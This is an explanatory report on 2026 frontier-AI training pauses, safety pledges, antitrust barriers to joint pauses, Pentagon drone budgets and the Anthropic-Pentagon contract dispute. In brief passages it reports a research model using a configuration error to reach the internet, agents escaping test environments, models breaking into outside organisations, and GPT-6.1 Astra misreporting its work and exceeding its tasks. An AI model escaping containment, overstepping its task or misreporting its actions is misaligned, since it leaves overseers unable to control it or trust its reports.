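| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days | Ended 1 October |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping in tests | Indefinite | Apparently still shelved |
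| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | A higher safety standard, no incident | At least six weeks | Still under way |

In the August pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI moved its safety experiments to the new secure systems first, so they could resume sooner than many others. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, but on 1 September was still holding back some small experimental runs.

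Astra reached customers a few weeks late. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed this to the pause and to extra safety work before the launch, without saying how much each contributed. OpenAI has not said how many weeks its research lost.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it wrote that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. It described a pause of several weeks that did not cover all training.

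OpenAI's second pause was shorter but broader. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Researchers who normally rely on these models to write code would have had to use older ones or work without them. If AI assistance explains as much of the recent acceleration as METR thinks, losing access to these models for 11 days could slow research more than stopping all training runs for the same period.

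During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, and OpenAI fixed these and blocked the models' internet access. OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

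While training was still paused, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that in some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. It behaved worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had described as its most obedient model so far. Shelving the model protected customers, but it did not require OpenAI to stop research on the model's successors.

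Rivals kept launching models. Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, according to 9to5Mac. During the 11 days in September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google. The launches show that a company that pauses can lose ground commercially within days. They aren't evidence that rivals sped up to take advantage, because these companies had almost certainly trained the models before they knew about OpenAI's pauses.

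### Anthropic's delay from November to January

Anthropic's postponement is the most relevant to pacing because it affects pre-training, the expensive first stage. It is also the only one of the five that a company says it began without an incident or a bad test result. Amodei announced it on 30 November with his proposals for legislation. He said Anthropic had raised the safety and security standard it required before training its next generation of models.

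The six-week delay is a larger share of the gap between American companies than of the gap between the United States and China. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of the gap with China, but it could be half of a three-month lead over another American company.

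At METR's four-month doubling rate, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows by about 27% in six weeks. Anthropic will probably lose less progress than that. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some, but far from all, of the delay. A company can also keep improving models it has already pre-trained.

Anthropic has delayed the full internal use of one advanced model for more testing. It will also try a 14-day wait before using any new model for research that makes AI more capable, with an exception for safety work. That wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

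OpenAI's proposal from the same day included no matching delay. Anthropic may extend its delay in January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety.

It is hard to tell how much these interruptions slowed AI. OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October, a period that includes both of its training pauses. It might have risen further without them. The pauses showed publicly for the first time that a leading company can stop its most important training for a week or two and recover, but they provide little evidence about whether a company would stop for a year.

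### Promises that companies can change

A company can abandon a voluntary limit as easily as it can adopt one. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a detailed safety policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each one, and Anthropic promised to define the fourth level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level precautions. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had by then set some capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had changed the policy in October 2024 and that the 2023 version was out of date.

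Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, according to Semafor, it would not pause unless it also had a significant lead over its competitors. A pause may not make the world safer if a careless company then overtakes a careful one. But the exception applies when the race is close, and in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, that is when competitors take the most risks.

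Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next training run, even though its American rivals were close behind or ahead. The weaker promise still allowed a pause, but it left the decision to the company's leaders at the time, and outsiders have no rule to hold them to.

Those leaders face strong financial pressure. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, so it now has shareholders who can sell if growth disappoints them. Martin notes that AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, and calls the market's reaction a strong incentive against slowing down. But Altman said that month that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, which suggests this pressure is not always decisive.

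The direct cost of a short delay may be modest. A company with $60 billion in annual sales would lose about $700 million if its sales fell by a tenth for six weeks. It would lose much more if business customers rebuilt their software around a rival's model and never came back. Long pauses are therefore likely to cost more per week than short ones, and a company that expects its rivals to keep going has more reason to resume early.

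### Antitrust law and joint pauses

Companies could solve this problem by all agreeing to stop at the same time, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a simple agreement to limit output as illegal without considering whether it had good effects.

Citing safety does not automatically make it legal to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and said that arguments for exempting an industry from competition should be made to Congress.

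European regulators have also punished companies for slowing down technology together. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A court might see an AI pause differently, because it would be meant to protect the public, whereas the diesel agreement made cars dirtier. But the case shows that companies can break the law by agreeing to limit technical progress, even without discussing prices.

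Companies can still take legally safer steps, such as pausing individually, sharing information about dangers, or lobbying together for a law. Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators is probably less risky than a joint pause, because it doesn't limit what either company produces. A promise by two companies to delay their next training runs by six weeks would be much closer to what the law forbids.

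A binding agreement is the obvious way to assure each AI company that the others will hold back, but it may violate antitrust law. A public announcement is legally safer, but the company that makes it can change its mind. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, though companies might use the exemption to protect their profits. Alternatively, the government could order all the companies to slow down, so that they would not need an agreement.

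### Open-weight models

Access limits and monitoring work only while a company runs the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it cannot take them back, and a pause does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best Chinese open-weight models lag about four to seven months behind closed models, so restrictions on closed models gain only about that much time.

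In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. If open-weight models lagged in hacking by as much as they do in general, they would have caught up with that model between June and September, and they would match the Astra of September 2026 between January and April 2027.

The lag could be longer for hacking than for other skills, because Chinese companies can't easily copy answers that OpenAI gives only to a few approved customers. But it could also be shorter, because models that get better at programming also tend to get better at finding flaws in programs.

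Defenders can use the months before open-weight models catch up to find and repair the most serious flaws. But a patch helps only those who install it, and many hospitals and small businesses are slow to update their systems. Some security researchers complain that OpenAI's access rules already put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. Wider access would help these defenders, but it would also give more attackers a chance to gain access. OpenAI has tried to manage this tradeoff by adding customers in stages, which becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up.

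## What armed forces are buying and why they want machines that act alone

The limits that AI companies put on their own models have little effect on most military drones and ground robots, which run much smaller models that other companies train. Armed forces are ordering these machines in very large numbers, but people still steer most of them. The United States has made the most ambitious funding request.

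### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

In August 2023 the Pentagon started the Replicator initiative, which aimed to field thousands of drones within two years, mainly to counter China in the Pacific. The Pentagon wanted "attritable" drones, meaning ones cheap enough to lose. The exact number fielded is secret, but by the deadline it seemed to be only hundreds, according to a Washington Times review that DroneXL (2026) cites.

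Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* gives several reasons for the shortfall. The chosen drones had persistent faults, cost too much and took too long to build, and some of the systems offered existed only as concepts. The Pentagon never obtained software that could command large groups of different drones. Replicator also had no budget line of its own, so officials repeatedly had to move money from other programs.

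In late 2025 a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), absorbed Replicator. DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence program or office.

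That comparison makes the growth look much faster than it is, because DAWG's request includes drone spending that used to be scattered across the armed forces. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request covers "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, maintenance and training. Totals for the whole Pentagon give a fairer comparison. In fiscal 2026 it sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. For 2027 it sought a combined $74.2 billion, 4.5 times as much.

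DAWG could also take up to five years to spend nearly all of its share. If it spread the money evenly, the yearly total would be about $31 billion, less than twice the 2026 request. Officials could instead spend the money in two years.

### What Congress has done with the request

Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the regular defence budget. The Pentagon put the other $53.6 billion in a separate $350 billion reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority, so Republicans would not have needed any Democratic votes. The Pentagon's budget chief, Jules Hurst, said reconciliation money was more flexible and suited one-off increases and fast-changing technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

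Congress has not passed the bill. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved the $1 billion for DAWG but called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated", as MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports. The full House later passed a budget outline that allowed only $60 billion for defence reconciliation, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

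Senate Republicans have tried to rescue part of the plan by adding $3 billion for DAWG to their draft of the regular defence budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. If this comes on top of the original $1 billion, the office would get about 7% of what the Pentagon requested.

Neither chamber's version is law. President Trump insisted on 2 December that the full defence request "cannot be cut", but reconciliation had apparently reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which would end the chance of a party-line bill. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December. Such laws normally hold spending at the previous year's rate, which would give DAWG about $19 million a month.

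After Congress approves money for machines, the military can still wait a long time to get them. Officials must first obligate the money, or legally commit it, usually by signing a contract. The contractor then delivers and gets paid, sometimes years later. In 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon about $150 billion through reconciliation, and almost a year later officials had obligated only half, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Betty McCollum, a senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the Pentagon took ten months to explain how it would spend the money, according to The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending*. Defense One doubts that DAWG has enough contracting officers, lawyers and managers to handle a budget of this size.

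The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for cheap drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. The Pentagon also wants to open an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027. A memo of 3 December set out the steps, but Rogers has signalled doubts about the plan, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

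### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine and Russia have built far more drones than Replicator did. The Ukrainian government said the country made more than two million in 2024. President Vladimir Putin said Russia would make about 1.4 million that year, ten times as many as in 2023. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, but the scale of drone use at the front makes figures in the millions believable.

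Very few of these drones could do much alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024 were AI-enhanced, or about 0.5%. The share has probably grown since. In 2025 Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit.

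Ground robots are much rarer than drones. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to supply its troops with 15,000 in 2025. Soldiers mostly use them to carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded and lay mines. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position north of Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. This kept infantry out of danger, but the machines were not autonomous, because people steered them from a distance.

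Humanoid robots have hardly moved beyond demonstrations. The American start-up Foundation sent two of its Phantom robots to Ukraine for trials in early 2026, according to TIME. Two machines are too few to show whether humanoids are useful in combat. Robots with wheels or tracks can already carry heavy loads over rough ground, and they are simpler and less likely to fall over than humanoids.

China does not publish a budget for autonomous weapons or the number it has delivered to its troops. At a parade in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. This proves that China can build such machines, but not that many units have them or that they work in combat. Chinese forces have no recent battlefield record from which to calculate hit rates.

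Even China's total military spending is uncertain. Trump claimed in December that it exceeds $4 trillion including subsidies, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027*. That figure is hard to believe because it would be about a fifth of China's economy. The Pentagon estimated $330–450 billion for 2024.

### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

The clearest military reason for autonomy is that radio links fail. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by radio while watching video from its camera, and the drone tends to lose contact just before it hits. If the target is a tank carrying a jammer, which transmits noise on the same frequencies, the noise gets stronger as the drone approaches, while the signal from the pilot, who may be several kilometres away, does not. The drone also has to descend, and hills or trees can then block the signal even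 without jamming.

Guidance software can take over for that last stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then finds the same vehicle in each new picture and steers towards it, so the attack continues even if the link drops. This is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has still chosen the target.

Bondar reports that such software raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her research relied on interviews with people in Ukraine's armed forces and drone industry rather than a controlled trial. Developers may remember their best results, and units may give the better drones to their better pilots. But the 10–20% figure fits a 2025 finding by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to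 reach their targets.

Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits its target 15% of the time. An army needs nearly seven drones per hit, at a cost of about $3,300. If adding a $1,500 kit to each drone raises the hit rate to 75%, the army needs about 1.3 drones per hit, at a cost of about $2,700. The army saves a modest amount of money, but its pilots fly only a fifth as many missions for the same number of hits.

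Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Nobody can jam the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but thousands of these drones have worked without being able to recognise a target. An army can also change frequencies or use relay drones. Whichever option, including autonomy, is cheapest and most reliable at the time will spread fastest.

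Robots on the ground lose contact even more easily. Russia tested its Uran-9, a remotely operated combat vehicle, in Syria in 2018. A Russian military research institute found that buildings and terrain cut its working range to a few hundred metres. Operators repeatedly lost control of it, twice for up to an hour and a half. A robot that could at least drive itself back to its starting point would have been much more useful.

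### More machines for each operator

Most attack drones need at least one pilot each, and often a second person to navigate or prepare the explosives. Pilots take weeks to train, and the enemy hunts them. An army with plenty of drones but few pilots therefore gains a lot if each pilot can manage more drones.

A tool for saving labour can gradually become an autonomous weapon without anyone deciding to build one. If a mission lasts 20 minutes and software does everything except choose the target, which takes the operator two minutes, one person could handle ten drones in turn. If all ten arrived at the same time, that saving would disappear unless the operator approved each target in a few seconds or let the software choose.

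Some evidence from combat suggests that drones that coordinate themselves need fewer people. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually to coordinate three drones. A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper three people could do work that would otherwise take nine. This is only one officer's comparison, and the swarms that planners describe have hundreds of drones.

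According to Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones*, Pentagon programs already aim to let one operator direct several machines, but fully autonomous coordination of large swarms is still a technical challenge, especially when the enemy disrupts communications. Jamming makes swarms more desirable, but also harder to build because the drones need radio links to coordinate with one another.

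Defense One argues that a person cannot approve every action when thousands of systems operate at once. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which does not necessarily mean that a person must approve each strike. Commanders could claim to meet that standard by setting limits beforehand on where and when the systems operate and what kinds of target they attack. How much judgment this leaves to a person depends on how tight those limits are.

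### Scarce soldiers and costly targets

Machines can also replace soldiers in the most dangerous jobs. In Ukraine, drones watch the roads behind the front so closely that carrying food and ammunition to a trench can be as dangerous as fighting in it. Benjamin Jensen, a military analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Task & Purpose that a machine could defend a frontline position in place of a soldier. Replacing soldiers appeals most to countries that are short of recruits or sensitive to casualties. There seem to be no reliable counts of the lives saved, partly because both sides hide their losses.

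Remote control already provides much of this benefit, since the operator can sit in a bunker several kilometres away. Autonomy helps further only when the link between operator and machine is poor or when operators are scarce too.

Armies also want drones because they destroy equipment worth far more than the drones cost. Watling and Reynolds estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Jensen says that in the war with Iran, drones costing about $100,000 have destroyed American-made radars worth millions. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and used them to attack bombers on their airfields. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten, but even ten bombers were worth vastly more than the drones.

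Defending against cheap drones can cost more than the drones. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) requests $6.1 billion for 1,429 Patriot interceptor missiles in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). That is about $4.3 million per missile, or 43 times the price of one of Jensen's drones. A defender who fires two missiles at each drone spends 86 times as much as the attacker. The defender may still be right to fire if the drone would otherwise hit a power station, but cannot keep doing so for long.

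This imbalance explains the demand for cheap machines better than the demand for autonomous ones. Drones that follow satellite navigation to fixed coordinates can exhaust air defences without recognising anything. Defenders have a stronger case for autonomy, because many drones may arrive within a minute and software can track and rank them faster than people can.

### Why machines arrive later than planned

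Besides Replicator, several American systems have done worse in the field than in demonstrations. Reuters reported that a software failure stalled a US Navy drone boat during a 2025 test off California, and another drone boat ran into it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril, because it kept crashing and missing targets. Companies can fix such faults, but an enemy keeps changing its jamming and camouflage in the meantime. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a Pentagon planner, says drones now evolve within weeks, whereas American weapons programs typically take years.

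Congress has been cautious about the more sophisticated machines. The House version of the annual defence policy bill cuts nearly $137 million from research on Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that would fly alongside crewed fighters, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

Simpler machines may arrive sooner. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion. The Army expected tens of thousands of drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. If the deliveries happen, the United States will have far more drones, but at around $2,900 each, most will probably have only limited autonomy.

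### Which uses need a frontier model

In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence examined the V2U, a Russian attack drone, and said it could search for and select targets on its own. The drone carried a small Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, which companies also use in warehouse robots and cameras. These modules draw tens of watts at most, thousands of times less than the racks of chips used for a frontier model.

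The V2U only has to recognise a few kinds of vehicle, so it doesn't need a frontier model. Even a weapon that selects its own targets can use software so small that a cap on frontier training wouldn't affect it.

| Military use | Where the software runs | Does it need a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering to a target that a person has marked | Small chip on the drone | No |
| Finding and selecting vehicles alone | Small chip on the drone | No |
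| Coordinating a group of drones | On the drones and at a ground station | Usually not |
| Finding objects in satellite pictures | Data centre | Usually not, specialised models can do it |
| Summarising intelligence and comparing plans | Data centre | It helps, though older models can do part of the work |
| Finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks | Data centre | Often, because capability matters most here |

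Even at headquarters, armies gained a lot before they adopted chatbots. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven, a system that combines sensor data and recognises objects in pictures, could do its targeting work with about 20 people, whereas a comparable operation in the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed more than 2,000. Most of this saving came from combining data and from specialised image recognition. It was measured in exercises, in which nobody was jamming the network or bombing the headquarters.

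Frontier models are more useful for reading large numbers of documents, writing code and proposing plans in ordinary language. Chinese researchers say a system based on DeepSeek's model evaluated 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours, according to a 2025 Reuters investigation. Reuters could not confirm every claim it examined. Speed is also not evidence that the plans were any good, and a fluent but mistaken plan could do more harm than a slow one. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so the Chinese army can keep using them whatever happens to later models.

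Slowing frontier AI development could still delay some drone software, because engineers use the best coding agents to write it. But they would keep the agents they already have, and they usually need pictures and test results from the battlefield more than they need better agents.

### How much of the money reaches frontier AI

The division of DAWG's $53.6 billion shows what the Pentagon mainly wants to buy:

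| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones and other uncrewed machines | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Moving supplies under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Software and methods for machines to work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Staff and institutions | $4.3 billion | 8% |

At least 32% would pay for hardware, and the share could reach about 84% if all the money for supplies and for defences against drones also goes to equipment. Some of that money will surely pay for software, so the true share is in between. Hurst told reporters that all the drone money would go into existing systems and technologies, which leaves little for building new frontier models.

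The full $54.6 billion equals about 7.5% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. Spread over five years, it would equal about 1.5% of that amount each year. The $4.5 billion for software equals roughly two days of the four companies' planned spending, and the $1 billion that the House committee approved equals half a day.

Contracts with frontier companies are smaller still. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1% of the four technology giants' yearly investment. Commercial customers and investors pay for nearly all frontier development, and the companies would have almost the same reason to continue if the Pentagon bought nothing.

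Another part of the reconciliation request would connect the military more closely to frontier AI. It sets aside $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is ten times the amount for drone software, and it could buy the same kinds of chips and data centres that the leading companies use. The Pentagon might use them mostly to run finished models on secret data, which would increase demand for chips without producing a more capable model. It could also let a company train models on them. For now, the money is in the same stalled bill as the drone funding.

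## How military adoption blocks limits: exemptions, suppliers and treaty talks

Governments that want these machines can exempt their armed forces from the rules they make for everyone else. The European Union did so in its AI Act of 2024. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. The lawmakers reasoned that EU countries are responsible for their own national security and that international law is better suited to regulating warfare.

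The EU AI Act's military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still applies to a system sold to both armies and police forces, and to a military system later used for civilian work, even temporarily. Developers of the largest general-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Also selling the model to an army doesn't remove these duties, though a defence ministry that built a model only for itself would probably be exempt.

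The Act doesn't limit the compute used for training, so the exemption has had little effect on the speed of AI development. The exemption leaves a large gap in the rules for weapons, but without it several governments might have refused to accept the Act. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

### The Pentagon's own rules

The United States has no general AI law from which to exempt its military. The Pentagon instead regulates its own autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban such weapons.

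Under the 2023 version, developers must test an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get input from its operator. Senior officials review the design before formal development begins, and again before troops receive the weapon.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including ship's guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles while an operator watches, and drones that chase a target a person has already chosen. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. Since the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

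Testing and review can delay a new weapon and may stop a bad one. But the directive doesn't limit how many autonomous weapons the Pentagon buys or how much they may do alone, and allies and rivals can't hold the Pentagon to it.

### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier could write its own limits into its contracts. Anthropic tried this, and its dispute with the Pentagon has produced an unusually detailed public record. Much of that record appears in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed emails, memos and sworn statements.

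American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, its terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also said AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

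NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon objected to letting a company decide. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

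On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

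After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to end all business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law in that case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one.

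The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Lin found that the company could not. Anthropic cannot access a model that runs on the Pentagon's systems or see what soldiers ask it. The company also had no technical means of enforcing its two limits, so they depended on the contract alone.

The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges to manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

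The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

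Anthropic's limits were partly in the contract and partly in the model, though the courts seem to disagree about which. The two disputed limits were contract terms, but Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial version.

The Pentagon can test each version of Claude before using it, and that version does not change afterward. This largely addresses the worry about sudden sabotage, but it does less to address the worry that a future version will refuse work the military has come to depend on. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

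For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with no decision yet, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

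### How much pressure a supplier can resist

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the full set of sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mainly because other customers also do defence work. A smaller company might have given in, and other suppliers now know how much a refusal could cost them.

Yet a supplier can evidently resist government pressure for a while if it has something the government badly wants. Anthropic kept its limits, and the government kept working with it. In April, while the designation was in dispute, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, the company's new model with strong hacking abilities.

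The limits protected the public only from military uses of Claude. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In January, Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, which leaves suppliers little room to set conditions. If all the leading companies insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have fewer alternatives, but agreeing to do so could raise the same antitrust problems that make joint pauses risky.

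The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about how the company's models could be used. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to train models faster, and the company's limits on use would not have slowed its research. The threat to use the Defense Production Act could matter more for the pace of AI development, because a government that considers a model essential to its armed forces might also resist a company's decision to shelve that model or stop work on the next one. No such case is publicly known.

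### Google and Project Maven

Google once went further than Anthropic and gave up a military project. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find objects in drone video automatically, and Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of Google employees protested. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

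Project Maven continued with other companies. The Pentagon later gave Palantir, a data-analysis company, a contract for Maven software with a ceiling of more than $1 billion. Google's departure may have delayed the project somewhat, but it mainly changed who did the work.

Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, co-wrote an explanation arguing that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. This platform also prompted the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions.

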